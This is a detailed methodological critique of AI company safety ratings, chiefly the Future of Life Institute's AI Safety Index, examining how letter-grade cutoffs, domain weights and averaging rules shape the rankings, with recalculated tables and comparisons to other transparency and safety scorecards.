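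The institute also concedes that reviewers' backgrounds shape their judgments, and that there is an "inherent tension" between letting them set their own weights and keeping grades consistent across reviewers and domains.

The effect of these private weights depends on who the reviewers are and which domains they grade. A reviewer who is equally strict with everyone lowers all nine companies' scores without changing their order, but one with different priorities can change the order. Axios notes that several members of the panel are prominent researchers and advocates who share significant concerns about advanced AI, so the private weights probably lean towards extreme risks. Two of the eight reviewers the Future of Life Institute listed for the previous edition, in December 2025, have left the panel, and Robert Trager of Oxford has joined.

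Experts can disagree a lot even when they grade the same thing. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) had three experts rate chatbots' responses for safety in mental health. Only about 27% of the variation in ratings came from real differences between responses, and the rest came from disagreement and error. The experts disagreed most on the highest-stakes items, and did so systematically because they followed different clinical schools. The nine companies in the Index are probably easier to tell apart, since some have detailed safety documents and others have almost none. Systematic disagreement can still affect their grades, because averaging removes random errors but not the effect of who is on the panel.

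On Governance & Accountability, some reviewers found "not much to evaluate" for DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Others noted that nobody had reported a whistleblower or a case of retaliation at these companies either. A fixed rule would help reviewers decide whether a lack of information deserves an F or a slightly better grade.

### The July 2026 grades

The number after each domain is its number of indicators.

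| Developer | Risk Assessment (6) | Current Harms (9) | Safety Frameworks (4) | Existential Safety (4) | Governance & Accountability (4) | Information Sharing (10) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | 2.01 |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | 1.32 |
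| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | 0.87 |
| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | 0.47 |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- | 0.33 |

The Future of Life Institute publishes the totals to two decimals but the domain results only as letters. Anyone who wants to test other domain weights has to convert the letters back into numbers, which loses information, as the results for fifth and sixth place show.

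### Why Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud swap places

Z.ai's overall score is 0.01 higher than Alibaba Cloud's, even though its letter grades are the same in five domains and worse in the sixth, Governance & Accountability, where Z.ai has an F and Alibaba Cloud has a D-.

Rebuilding the totals from the letters reverses the order:

- Z.ai: (0 + 1.7 + 0.7 + 0 + 0 + 1.0) / 6 = 0.57
- Alibaba Cloud: (0 + 1.7 + 0.7 + 0 + 0.7 + 1.0) / 6 = 0.68

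Both figures are well below the published ones. All nine companies' figures fall short, by amounts ranging from 0.06 for Google DeepMind to 0.31 for Z.ai, probably because the institute rounds each average down to a letter. Under that rule, a C+ covers averages from 2.3 to just under 2.7, and an F covers averages from zero to just under 0.7. All nine published totals fit the rule.

Z.ai's total of 0.88 means that its six domain scores add up to about 5.3, but its letter grades add up to only 3.4. The other 1.9 points are decimals dropped when scores are converted to letters. For Alibaba Cloud, the dropped decimals add up to about 1.1. In governance, Z.ai's F could be an average of 0.65 and Alibaba Cloud's D- an average of 0.70, a gap of 0.05 instead of the 0.7 between the letters. Z.ai would then need only slightly higher scores in the other domains to finish ahead. Based on the letters alone,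 Z.ai's total could be from 0.57 to 1.07 and Alibaba Cloud's from 0.68 to 1.12.

The published order is better because it uses the full averages, but a lead of 0.01 is tiny. If five reviewers graded a domain and one of them raised a company's grade from D to D+, its domain score would rise by 0.3/5 = 0.06 and its total by 0.01.

The same thing happened in the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025). It ranked xAI fourth with 1.17 and Z.ai fifth with 1.12, but scores calculated from their letter grades reverse that order, with 0.88 for xAI and 0.95 for Z.ai.

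### Four places that the domain weights hardly affect

In 31 of the 36 pairs of companies, one company's letter grades are at least as high as the other's in every domain and higher in at least one. Among the eight models from the Atlas, the same was true of 4 of the 28 pairs. Most changes to the domain weights therefore can't change the index's ranking much, and the top four places are the least likely to change.

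Google DeepMind has a higher letter than Meta in every domain, so no weights can put Meta ahead, whatever the exact scores behind the letters. The order within the two pairs above them is slightly less certain because some of their letters match. Anthropic and OpenAI both have a C+ in Risk Assessment, but the institute says OpenAI leads that domain, with broader tests and more varied work with outside testers. That lead must be smaller than 0.4, the width of the C+ range, and even a 0.4 lead would put OpenAI ahead overall only if Risk Assessment counted for more than 56% of the total, up from 16.7%.

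OpenAI and Google DeepMind received the same letter grades in Current Harms and Information Sharing, though Google DeepMind might be ahead by a fraction of a point in either. Google DeepMind would take second place only if one of those domains counted for more than half the total.

Meta's fourth place is the least secure of these positions because it has a D- in Current Harms, while Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each have a C-. One reviewer called Meta "notorious for kids' safety issues". Based on the letter grades, Alibaba Cloud would rank above Meta if Current Harms made up more than 39% of the total, and Z.ai would if Current Harms made up more than 44%.

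Weighting the indicators differently could also change the domain grades. Safety Frameworks is the domain to check, because SaferAI, using the same four headings, rates Meta's framework just above Google DeepMind's. If the reviewers had agreed with SaferAI and put Meta 0.3 ahead in that domain, Google DeepMind would still lead overall unless Safety Frameworks counted for more than 77% of the overall score. AI Lab Watch, which covers a wider range of evidence than frameworks, also puts Google DeepMind well ahead of Meta, by 20% to 5%, as Stelling and colleagues report.

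Grades may agree so closely across domains because companies that take safety seriously do better at everything, which is plausible for Anthropic at one end and Mistral at the other. Or reviewers may form an overall impression of a company and let it influence each grade, which psychologists call a halo effect. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026), which describes a panel rating of software vendors, treats very high consistency across unrelated dimensions as a warning sign of a halo effect. It also recommends reporting how far raters agree, but says it could not do so because its own panel's individual scores were lost. The institute could calculate and publish the level of agreement among its reviewers without naming any of them.

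### Fifth place and below

The next table shows the ranking recalculated from the domain letter grades under four weightings. The third column drops Current Harms. The fourth weights each domain by its number of indicators, which gives Information Sharing 27%, Current Harms 24%, Risk Assessment 16% and the other three 11% each. The last uses only Risk Assessment, Safety Frameworks and Information Sharing, the domains that come closest to rating what companies publish.

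| Developer | Published total | Letters, equal weights | Without Current Harms | Weighted by indicators | Three domains only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (1st) | 2.55 (1st) | 2.52 (1st) | 2.68 (1st) | 2.77 (1st) |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (2nd) | 2.10 (2nd) | 2.12 (2nd) | 2.19 (2nd) | 2.43 (2nd) |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (3rd) | 1.95 (3rd) | 1.94 (3rd) | 2.10 (3rd) | 2.33 (3rd) |
| Meta | 1.32 (4th) | 1.05 (4th) | 1.12 (4th) | 1.06 (4th) | 1.43 (4th) |
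| Z.ai | 0.88 (5th) | 0.57 (6th) | 0.34 (7th) | 0.76 (6th) | 0.57 (tied 6th) |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (6th) | 0.68 (5th) | 0.48 (6th) | 0.84 (5th) | 0.57 (tied 6th) |
| xAI | 0.65 (7th) | 0.45 (7th) | 0.54 (5th) | 0.49 (7th) | 0.90 (5th) |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (8th) | 0.23 (8th) | 0.14 (tied 8th) | 0.36 (8th) | 0.23 (tied 8th) |
| Mistral | 0.33 (9th) | 0.12 (9th) | 0.14 (tied 8th) | 0.19 (9th) | 0.23 (tied 8th) |

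*Own calculation from the published domain letters.*

Weighting by indicators changes only the order of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which the letters had already reversed. Dropping Current Harms moves xAI from seventh to fifth. In all five pairs where neither company dominates the other, the company that is otherwise ahead has the lower grade in Current Harms. Meta trails Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud in that domain, and xAI trails Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek.

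A rating of safety reports could reasonably leave out Current Harms, which the institute says covers "demonstrated safety outcomes rather than commitments or processes". Four of the domain's nine indicators are benchmark results, which depend on how a model behaves, not on what its developer wrote about it. xAI publishes a framework and some test results, while Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud publish much less, so a reader interested only in disclosure could well rank xAI above both. But a reader choosing a chatbot for a school would want Current Harms to count for more than a sixth.

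xAI's rise is less certain than the letters suggest, because they understate Z.ai's total by 0.31 and xAI's by only 0.20. Using the published totals, xAI is sure to pass both Chinese companies only if its average in Current Harms was below about 0.26, meaning nearly every reviewer failed it. If its F represents an average of 0.6, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai could both stay ahead, depending on their own exact scores. The institute could settle this by publishing the domain scores.

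Mistral told Axios that the approach penalizes open-source efforts like its own. Its models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and modify them. This makes it hard for any open-weight developer to satisfy one indicator in Current Harms, which covers whether a company stops users from removing safeguards by retraining a model. But Mistral also has four Fs and a D- in the other five domains, so even without Current Harms, its letter grades would at best tie it with DeepSeek for last.

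Existential Safety affects the ranking less than any other domain, although the institute singles it out as a subject that the leading governance frameworks don't explicitly address. The highest grade in the domain is a D+ and six companies have an F, so it can separate two companies' totals by at most 0.22 points when they are computed from the letter grades, compared with 0.50 for Governance & Accountability. Doubling its weight mostly lowers everyone's total and doesn't change the order based on letter grades.

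## Where the letter grades begin and end

In July 2026, OpenAI's grade in the AI Safety Index dropped from C+ to C because its score fell from 2.31 to 2.28, crossing the cutoff between the two grades. Google DeepMind's score fell by more than twice as much, from 2.08 to 2.01, but it kept its C because it didn't cross a cutoff.

The Future of Life Institute takes its letter values from the scale that American universities use for grade averages. They run from 4.3 for an A+ down to 0.7 for a D- in steps of 0.3 or 0.4, and an F is 0. The institute calls these values "grade boundaries" but doesn't explain how it grades a score between two of them. The July 2026 figures suggested that it rounds down, which makes a 2.66 a C+. Rounding to the nearest value, 2.7, would make it a B-.

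### Every total fits the stricter rule

The totals from the two previous editions confirm that the institute rounds down. The last column of the table shows the letter each company would have received in July 2026 if the institute had rounded to the nearest value instead.

| Developer | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 | July 2026, nearest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 C+ | 2.67 C+ | 2.66 C+ | B- |
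| OpenAI | 2.10 C | 2.31 C+ | 2.28 C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 C- | 2.08 C | 2.01 C | C |
| Meta | 1.06 D | 1.10 D | 1.32 D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.62 F | 1.12 D | 0.88 D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | not rated | 0.98 D- | 0.87 D- | D |
| xAI | 1.23 D | 1.17 D | 0.65 F | D- |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 F | 1.02 D | 0.47 F | D- |
| Mistral | not rated | not rated | 0.33 F | F |

*Scores and letters from the three editions; the last column is own calculation. The July 2025 edition lists Z.ai under its earlier name, Zhipu AI.*

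All 24 totals fit the rule that a company gets the highest letter whose value its score reaches. Rounding to the nearest value would have changed 13 of the 24 letters. The Future of Life Institute also gave each company a numerical score in each domain in its July 2025 edition, and those 42 scores fit the same rule.

The institute hasn't always copied its letters correctly. DeepSeek's 0.85 for Current Harms in July 2025 is a D- in the table for that domain and a D in the main scorecard. OpenAI's 2.28 is a C in the July 2026 scorecard but a C+ in the text on the rankings.

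The Future of Life Institute's web page for the December 2025 edition gives values only for whole letter grades, from A at 4.0 to F at 0, so readers can't tell from it why DeepSeek's 1.02 earned a D and Alibaba Cloud's 0.98 a D-.

### What a few hundredths can do

In December 2025, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud got different letter grades although their scores were 0.04 apart. xAI scored 0.15 higher than DeepSeek but got the same grade. Anthropic has scored between 0.03 and 0.06 below the cutoff for a B- in all three editions. Meta rose to a D+ in July 2026 with a score 0.02 above the cutoff.

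The scorecard also marks changes in letter grade with arrows. OpenAI has a downward arrow because a 0.03 drop in its score lowered its letter grade. Alibaba Cloud's score fell by 0.11, but it has no arrow because its grade was D- both times.

OpenAI's downgrade is weak evidence that its practices got worse. Three of its domain letters fell, two rose and one stayed the same. Its total was based on at most 42 grades, from seven reviewers in six domains, so raising any four of them by one step would have been enough to restore the C+. The panel and the list of indicators had also changed since December.

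### Rounding to the nearest value

Nearest-value rounding alone would raise the July 2026 grades of six of the nine companies by one step. Anthropic would have a B-, OpenAI a C+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D, and xAI and DeepSeek a D-. Google DeepMind, Meta and Mistral would keep their letters.

Under the other rule, some of the institute's findings would need rewording. The institute points out that no company scored above a C+, but Anthropic would have had a B- in all three editions. It also supports the claim that inadequate safety is a global problem by noting that the three failing companies come from the United States, China and Europe, but only Mistral would fail. The claim would still hold, since six companies from across the three regions have totals below 1.4 on a scale where a D is worth 1.0.

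OpenAI and Z.ai would also have kept their December letters, so two of the four downgrades in July 2026 depend on the rounding rule.

Neither rule is wrong. The institute's is stricter, and the institute has applied it consistently to the totals. Rounding to the nearest value would also produce narrow misses. The cutoff between an F and a D- would be 0.35, and Mistral scored 0.33.

### From letters to numbers and back

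Some information is lost on the way to the overall grade. A reviewer who thinks a company falls between a C+ and a B- has to pick one. An A and an F average to 2.0, the same as two Cs, so the average hides a serious disagreement. The final letter also doesn't show how close the company came to the next grade.

The institute averages the domain scores rather than their letters, which avoids a further loss of precision. In the July 2025 edition, averaging the letters would have lowered OpenAI's score from 2.10 to 1.95, Google DeepMind's from 1.76 to 1.67, and Meta's from 1.06 to 0.88, and each company would have dropped one grade.

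OpenAI's F for Existential Safety in that edition came from an average score of 0.67, so at least one reviewer must have given it more than an F. DeepSeek's F in the same domain came from an average of 0. The 0.67 kept OpenAI's overall grade at a C, because counting the F as 0 would have lowered its total to 1.98, a C-.

Averaging also treats the letters as evenly spaced, although reviewers only put companies into ordered categories. Once the letters are numbers, the step from D to C is as large as the step from B to A, and one reviewer's upgrade can cancel another's downgrade. A reviewer might think that having some plan for controlling dangerous models, instead of none, matters far more than turning a good plan into an excellent one. The average can reflect that view only if the reviewer adjusts the letters to allow for it. Most of the reviewers are university teachers, so they may well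 grade with equal steps in mind, but the institute doesn't report asking them.

The distances are also uneven at the bottom. An F is 0.7 below a D-, while every other step is 0.3 or 0.4, because the scale has no F+. This makes a single F costly. Suppose three reviewers grade the safeguards of the two imaginary developers from earlier. Alder gets a B, a C and an F, and Birch gets a C- from all three:

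- Alder: (3.0 + 2.0 + 0) / 3 = 1.67, a D+
- Birch: (1.7 + 1.7 + 1.7) / 3 = 1.7, a C-

Birch wins, although two of the three reviewers thought Alder was better. If an F were worth 0.4, an ordinary step below a D-, Alder would score 1.8, a C-, and finish ahead.

Raising the value of an F from 0 to 0.4 would probably not change the ranking in the July 2026 results. Recalculating the totals from the domain letters with this value leaves all nine companies in the same order, but it brings the lowest totals closer to the rest, with Mistral's rising from 0.12 to 0.45. This test is rough because it changes the value of the domain letters, not of the individual reviewers' grades.

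### Bands in other ratings

The AI Transparency Atlas colors its percentages, with breaks at 50% and 80%, which are just round numbers. The eight models recalculated earlier show that the choice of weights can change a model's color when its score is near a break. With the Atlas's own weights, three models score above 80, and Gemini 1.5 Pro misses by one point. With equal section weights, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick would also score above 80. If only the two safety sections counted, Grok 3 would score exactly 80, and the Atlas would need a rule for scores that fall on a break.

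SaferAI defines its bands in words, such as "partly" for 25% and "moderately" for 50%. A reader can check these descriptions against the text of a company's framework, but can't do that with a color or a letter. The words don't describe the total score well, though. Anthropic's 34% falls between "partly" and "moderately", but it includes both 100% for how often Anthropic evaluates its models and 0% for looking for unknown risks.

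*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system that uses the same letters as the AI Safety Index, but its grades depend on how 18 models behaved on 19 public safety benchmarks, not on what their developers published. The dashboard converts scores from 0 to 100 into fifteen grades, from F- to A+. The paper doesn't list the cutoffs, but the letters fit fifteen equal bands of about 6.7 points each. A score of 73.3 gets a B and 73.4 gets a B+, and the eleventh of fifteen equal bands would end between those two scores.

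They call their grades absolute, meaning that a model's letter doesn't depend on how other models do. The AI Safety Index is absolute in the same sense. But neither ties its cutoffs to an amount of risk, so readers can't tell from an absolute grade whether a model is safe enough to release. Dividing a scale into equal parts and copying one from universities are both conventions.

The same letter can therefore mean very different things. xAI has a C+ on the dashboard, with a score of 59.6, but an F in the AI Safety Index, where a C+ is the highest grade any company has. Both grades can be right, since xAI's models may refuse harmful requests fairly often while the company has weak policies.

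The dashboard also shows that the choice of average can matter more than the cutoffs. It can score a model on its average answer or its worst answer to each test item, and the 18 models score 14 to 37 points lower on their worst answers. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct drops from 72.4 to 35.8, which is a fall from a B to a D+ if the bands are equal.

### What the letters became in the news

News reports mostly repeated the letters, so the cutoffs shaped what readers learned. eWeek wrote of a "C+ ceiling", which is only 0.04 above Anthropic's score. It gave only the letter F for xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, so its readers could not tell that xAI's 0.65 was about twice Mistral's 0.33, or that xAI's score was closer to Alibaba Cloud's, which earned a D-, than to Mistral's.

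If the grades had been rounded to the nearest value, eWeek would have had to report that no major lab scored above a B-, and it would have had one failing company to name instead of three. It advised buyers to ask vendors for current test results, independent testing and incident procedures, whatever their grade, and that advice would have been just as sound.

### Why use letters, and how to improve them

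Letter grades are familiar, and they keep readers from taking tiny differences seriously. Anthropic's scores of 2.64, 2.67 and 2.66 are practically the same, and three C+ grades make that clearer than the numbers do. Z.ai scored 0.01 higher than Alibaba Cloud, but both got a D-. However, letters exaggerate small differences between scores on either side of a grade boundary.

Evidence on how people read such grades is limited. Emmerson and colleagues asked 21 volunteers to explore their dashboard and fill in a questionnaire. Twenty said they understood what the score represented, but only ten said they understood what it did not represent. Twelve agreed that the dashboard made clear that one overall score isn't enough to call a company safe. The sample was small and the answers were self-reported, but they suggest that people may find a grade easy to understand and still read too much into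 it.

The simplest remedy is to print the number next to every letter, as the dashboard does. The Future of Life Institute already does this for the totals and did it for the domains in July 2025, so its method allows this. The institute could also show an arrow only when the score changes by at least a set amount, so that a company that lost 0.03 would not look worse than one that lost 0.11.

A range would show how much a grade depends on any one reviewer. The institute could recalculate each total seven times, leaving out a different reviewer each time, and publish the highest and lowest results without revealing anyone's grades. Suppose all seven reviewers graded OpenAI in every domain, and one of them was always a full letter below the other six. Leaving that reviewer out would raise the total by 0.14, from 2.28 to 2.42, and the scorecard could then show "C to C+". Readers would lose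 the single letter, but they would see that a move from C+ to C might mean nothing.

Neither remedy gives the cutoffs a meaning. To do that, the institute would have to say what a company must do to earn each grade. For example, it might require a published safety framework for a D and an outside review of the company's safety tests for a B. A company would then move up a grade by doing something anyone could check, rather than by gaining a few hundredths of a point in an average.

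The institute could use the law to set the passing mark. Its grading sheets already list the relevant duties under SB 53, other state laws and the EU's code of practice, so it could reserve the F for companies that fall short of them. But companies in different countries face different rules, which is why the sheets also include an explanation of Chinese regulation for the reviewers. A legal passing mark would either hold some companies to laws that don't apply to them or give the same letter a different meaning in each country.

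## Whether strong sections may make up for missing ones

A passing mark applies to the total, and developers can reach the same total in very different ways. AI Transparency Atlas gives Alibaba's Qwen3-Max 61 of 100 points, which it labels moderate coverage, but only 4 of the 25 points (16%) for safety evaluation. That section's four heaviest subsections (disallowed content, jailbreaks, hallucinations and deception) are worth 4 points each, so the program can have found documentation for at most one of them.

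Qwen3-Max's high scores for model details and training data make up for much of what is missing. The same kind of compensation helped Alder beat Birch. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) explains that decision theorists call a rule compensatory if it allows such trade-offs. Under a non-compensatory rule, a poor result on any critical criterion limits the overall result, however good the other results are.

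### The price of an omission

In a weighted average, one extra point on section i offsets the loss of wᵢ/wⱼ points on section j, where wᵢ and wⱼ are the sections' weights. With the Atlas's weights, ten extra points on model details (15%) offset the loss of six on safety evaluation (25%). Documenting the training dataset earns 7 points, the same as documenting both jailbreak tests (4) and bias tests (3). A card that covered everything except the two safety sections would score 55 and still count as moderate coverage.

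Mamirov and colleagues chose their weights to reflect how important each disclosure is, but a disclosure's importance doesn't determine how much of another could make up for its absence. Someone can think jailbreak tests matter more than a description of the training data without thinking that enough of the second can replace the first. *Monitoring multidimensional phenomena with a multicriteria composite performance interval approach* (2021) cites earlier work that advises against plain weighted averages when the weights express importance.

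### Three other rules

The geometric mean multiplies the section scores instead of adding them, with the weights as exponents:

G = s₁^w₁ × s₂^w₂ × … × sₙ^wₙ

With scores written as fractions, sections at 100% drop out because 1 to any power is 1. For Qwen3-Max, that leaves

0.16^0.25 × 0.55^0.20 × 0.933^0.15 × 0.867^0.15 × 0.70^0.10 × 0.40^0.05 = 0.501

or 50.1 out of 100. The first factor, for safety evaluation, is 0.63, so that section alone takes away more than a third of the score. GPT-5, which differs from Qwen3-Max only on the two safety sections, has a geometric mean of 85.4, so its lead grows from 26 points to 35.

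The lowest-section rule gives each model its worst section score, min(s₁, …, sₙ). That is 16 for Qwen3-Max and 40 for GPT-5.

With a required minimum, a card passes only if sₖ ≥ mₖ for every section k that has a minimum mₖ. The table sets the minimum at 50% for the two safety sections, because the website labels anything lower "limited coverage". At that minimum, GPT-5 passes and Qwen3-Max fails.

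| Model | Weighted average | Geometric mean | Lowest section | Lower of the two safety sections | 50% minimum on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 93.5 | 92.1 | 40 | 90 | Pass |
| GPT-5 | 87.0 | 85.4 | 40 | 80 | Pass |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.0 | 85.1 | 70 | 70 | Pass |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 79.0 | 78.3 | 70 | 70 | Pass |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.5 | 75.9 | 60 | 60 | Pass |
| Grok 3 | 75.5 | 72.7 | 40 | 64 | Pass |
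| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0 | 63.4 | 44 | 44 | Fail |
| Qwen3-Max | 61.0 | 50.1 | 16 | 16 | Fail |

*Own calculation from the section percentages on the Atlas website, copy of 3 April 2026.*

The geometric mean favors balanced cards, and using it here leaves all eight models in their published order. It limits how far strong sections can make up for weak ones but doesn't prevent it. *A Comparative Review of Methods to Create a Composite Index* (2026), which notes that the Human Development Index uses the geometric mean, says that a proportional gain in one component can still fully offset a proportional loss in another. With two equally weighted sections, scores of 20 and 80 give 40, the same as scoring 40 on both.

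Zeros are a bigger problem. If GPT-5 lacked the one item in the Atlas's risk mitigations section, its weighted average would fall by 4 points, to 83, but its geometric mean would fall to 0. *The Token Efficiency Index* (2026), a proposed rating of how efficiently organizations use AI, avoids this by replacing any score below one billionth with one billionth. That would give GPT-5 a total of 37. Replacing the zero with 1% would give it 71, so the choice of an arbitrary constant would change the total by 34 points.

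The lowest-section rule rewards a developer only for improving its weakest section. Under this rule, Grok 4 drops from first place to a tie for fifth because of its score for implementation and sustainability, and Gemini 2.5 Pro moves ahead of GPT-5 despite scoring less than half as much on safety evaluation. The rule makes more sense if it covers only the two safety sections, as in the fifth column.

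A required minimum limits how much can be missing, but it doesn't measure how good a card is above that limit. Similarly, FAR.AI, a research non-profit, writes in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that a model that meets its minimum standard for safeguards may still be insecure, while one that falls short can be broken by attacks that competitors already defend against. A required minimum also brings back the problem of cutoffs. At a minimum of 70%, Llama 4 Maverick and Grok 3 would fail as well, and at 71% so would Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro, leaving only Grok 4 and GPT-5.

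Even a very high average can hide a failure. *MERCI Cards* (2026) reports on an AI system that writes analytical reports and averaged 0.92 across its quality checks. If every check had required at least 0.80, the system would have failed two, one on its comparison of methods and one on its account of limitations.

Raters can also mix the rules. According to *An Italian Gender Equality Index* (2025), the EU's Gender Equality Index takes ordinary averages of its 27 indicators at the lowest level and geometric means at the levels above. Strong indicators can then make up for small gaps within a subject, but a weak subject still lowers the total. The geometric means in the table work the same way, since each section percentage is an ordinary sum of points.

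### The same rules in the other ratings

Anthropic leads OpenAI by a point when SaferAI's four published dimension scores are combined with an ordinary average. With a geometric mean and the same weights, OpenAI leads by 33.0 to 32.4. That gap is small enough for rounding in the published scores to matter, but OpenAI's lowest dimension score is also higher, at 28 compared with Anthropic's 21.

If Stanford's transparency index used a geometric mean of its three domains, Google would rank first among the nine frontier developers with 38.4, followed by Amazon with 35.3 and Anthropic, which leads the published ranking, with 33.1. OpenAI would fall from fourth to seventh, with 19.5, because it has only one point for data, computing and other inputs. A second point there would raise its score to 24.6, while one more point for how people use the model would add 0.3. Mistral would score 0 because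 it has no points for inputs.

*The Token Efficiency Index* takes a large gap between the arithmetic and geometric means as a sign that strong sections are offsetting a real weakness. That is true of Anthropic here, but the weakness is secrecy about training data and computing resources, not about safety. A geometric mean lowers a developer's total for any weak section, so a rater who cares about missing danger tests still has to say which sections a developer may not skip.

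Six of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index have at least one F, so their geometric mean is 0 if an F counts as 0. If each company's overall grade were its lowest section grade, Anthropic and OpenAI would get a D+, Google DeepMind a D, and the other six an F. The Existential Safety section alone would then set the grades of the top four companies, though it hardly affects the published ranking.

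### Average answers and worst answers

The dashboard that Emmerson and colleagues built in September 2026 organizes evidence under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and offers both mean and worst-case scores. It grades models' behavior, so its results don't measure the quality of a system card.

The pipeline uses 1,188 test items on four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. For each item, it poses the question in four altered forms, such as a paraphrase or a change from formal to casual language, and places the request in a realistic work setting. The mean uses the answers to all these versions. The worst-case score keeps only the lowest score for each item and then averages across items. Good answers to other versions of an item therefore can't make up for a bad one, but a good result on one item can still make up for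 a bad result on another.

Claude Sonnet 5 lost the least in the worst case, falling from 87.9 to 73.1, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct lost the most. The mean conceals a large difference among three models that score almost the same:

| Model | Mean | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (Meta) | 72.4 | 35.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B (Google) | 72.4 | 50.3 |
| Qwen 3.7 Flash (Alibaba) | 72.3 | 49.3 |

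Only 5 of the 153 pairs of models change order, though, so the choice between mean and worst case affects a model's grade far more than its rank.

Part of the drop is mechanical, because the lowest of several scores cannot rise as a tester adds versions. Some versions may also test something different from the original. A person who compared 96 altered questions with their originals judged that 83% tested the same harm, but only 67% of those on manipulation did. One badly altered question can set an item's worst-case score but has less effect on its mean.

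### A reporting standard with no total

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for how model reports should describe benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities. The standard has 28 criteria in six categories and draws on advice from 23 experts in government, academia, civil society and AI companies.

| Category | Criteria | One of the things a report should state |
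|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Which results would rule a dangerous capability in or out |
| Test construction and grading | 9 | How many questions the test has |
| Model elicitation | 3 | What the testers did to draw out the model's full ability |
| Model performance | 3 | How uncertain the score is |
| Baseline performance | 5 | How human experts did on the same test |
| Interpretation of results | 5 | How long staff had to consider the results before release |

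A grader gives 1 point if the report satisfies a criterion, 0.5 if it does so partially and 0 if it doesn't. Each criterion lists the minimum information needed for half a point and the further details needed for a full point. The grader scores each test in the report separately, except in the last category, which applies once to the whole report. The grader considers only the report itself. If a benchmark's original paper gives human scores but the developer's report leaves them out, the report gets no credit for them, whereas the Atlas would search the web for the missing information.

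McCaslin and colleagues don't add up the points in STREAM. They regard every criterion as necessary for outsiders to understand, scrutinize and replicate a test, so in their view a report that falls short on any of them doesn't provide enough information. In effect, STREAM sets a required minimum on every item, and strong items can't make up for weak ones. They still give half points to recognize honest but incomplete efforts, and they show the results as a colored chart.

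The strictness is easier to defend for some criteria than for others. Nobody can interpret a score without knowing which version of the model was tested. But STREAM also includes a criterion for predicting how well the model might perform in the coming months, and an outsider could still check everything the developer did without that prediction. McCaslin and colleagues also warn against using the standard to judge whether a model is safe, since a report can fully describe a badly flawed test.

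Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), three of STREAM's authors, later applied it in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* They compared the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from spring 2025, before STREAM came out. For most tests, two of the researchers scored independently, then all three settled the differences. They also invited the companies to object.

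They count 23 criteria instead of 28 because some of the 28 are alternatives, with separate questions for tests graded by people and by a model, and for tests with and without a human comparison. Each of 16 criteria was at least partially satisfied by at least one report, and 8 of those were fully satisfied by at least one. No report even partially satisfied the other 7, which include giving a sample question and stating what evidence would have changed the developer's conclusion.

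Individual tests did much worse than this combined best practice. The o3 report at least partially met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test of laboratory protocols and 8 of 22 for a set of long questions about biological risk. The best result for any test was 11 of 23 in the Claude 4 report and 5 of 19 in the Gemini report.

Reed and colleagues give these counts but no total for any report. They wanted to show developers what they could copy from each other, and a total wouldn't help with that. STREAM's own rule wouldn't separate the three reports, because all of them fail it.

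Their examples are also the best evidence against letting strong sections of a safety report make up for missing ones. The report for o3 gives both o3 and its predecessor o1 a score of 59% on a virology test, which suggests no progress. But OpenAI had used an easier multiple-choice version, and when the test's makers ran the version they recommend, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. The Gemini report compares the model only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts, the model was ahead on three of the six tests and possibly level on the rest, though for one test the human scores came from a harder version. A longer description of the model's architecture would not have shown readers either result.

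### An A-to-F rubric without a final grade

A year before STREAM, Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, had already argued against a single grade. They wrote when only four companies had published a framework, and they illustrated the rubric with five invented ones instead of grading the real ones. It has seven criteria, which 21 indicators make more concrete:

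- whether the framework would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it (credibility, robustness)
- whether the company will follow it (feasibility, compliance, empowerment of the staff in charge)
- whether outsiders can check (transparency, external scrutiny)

Each criterion gets one of six grades from A to F, including E. Each grade has a written definition. A C, for example, means the framework satisfies the core of the criterion but has notable room for improvement, and shows an effort just short of what the stakes require. Graders could use the rubric in surveys, in expert panels that discuss and revise their grades, or in audits with access to confidential information.

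Alaga and colleagues cite equal weighting as one reason not to publish an overall grade. They write that a framework with Fs on credibility and robustness and As on everything else would not deserve praise. On the AI Safety Index's scale, those five As and two Fs would average 2.86, a B-, higher than any company has scored in that index.

They also expect readers to average the seven grades in their heads, so they suggest that graders may need a formula after all, and sketch one in a footnote:

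(weight 1 × Effectiveness) × (weight 2 × Adherence) × (weight 3 × Assurance)

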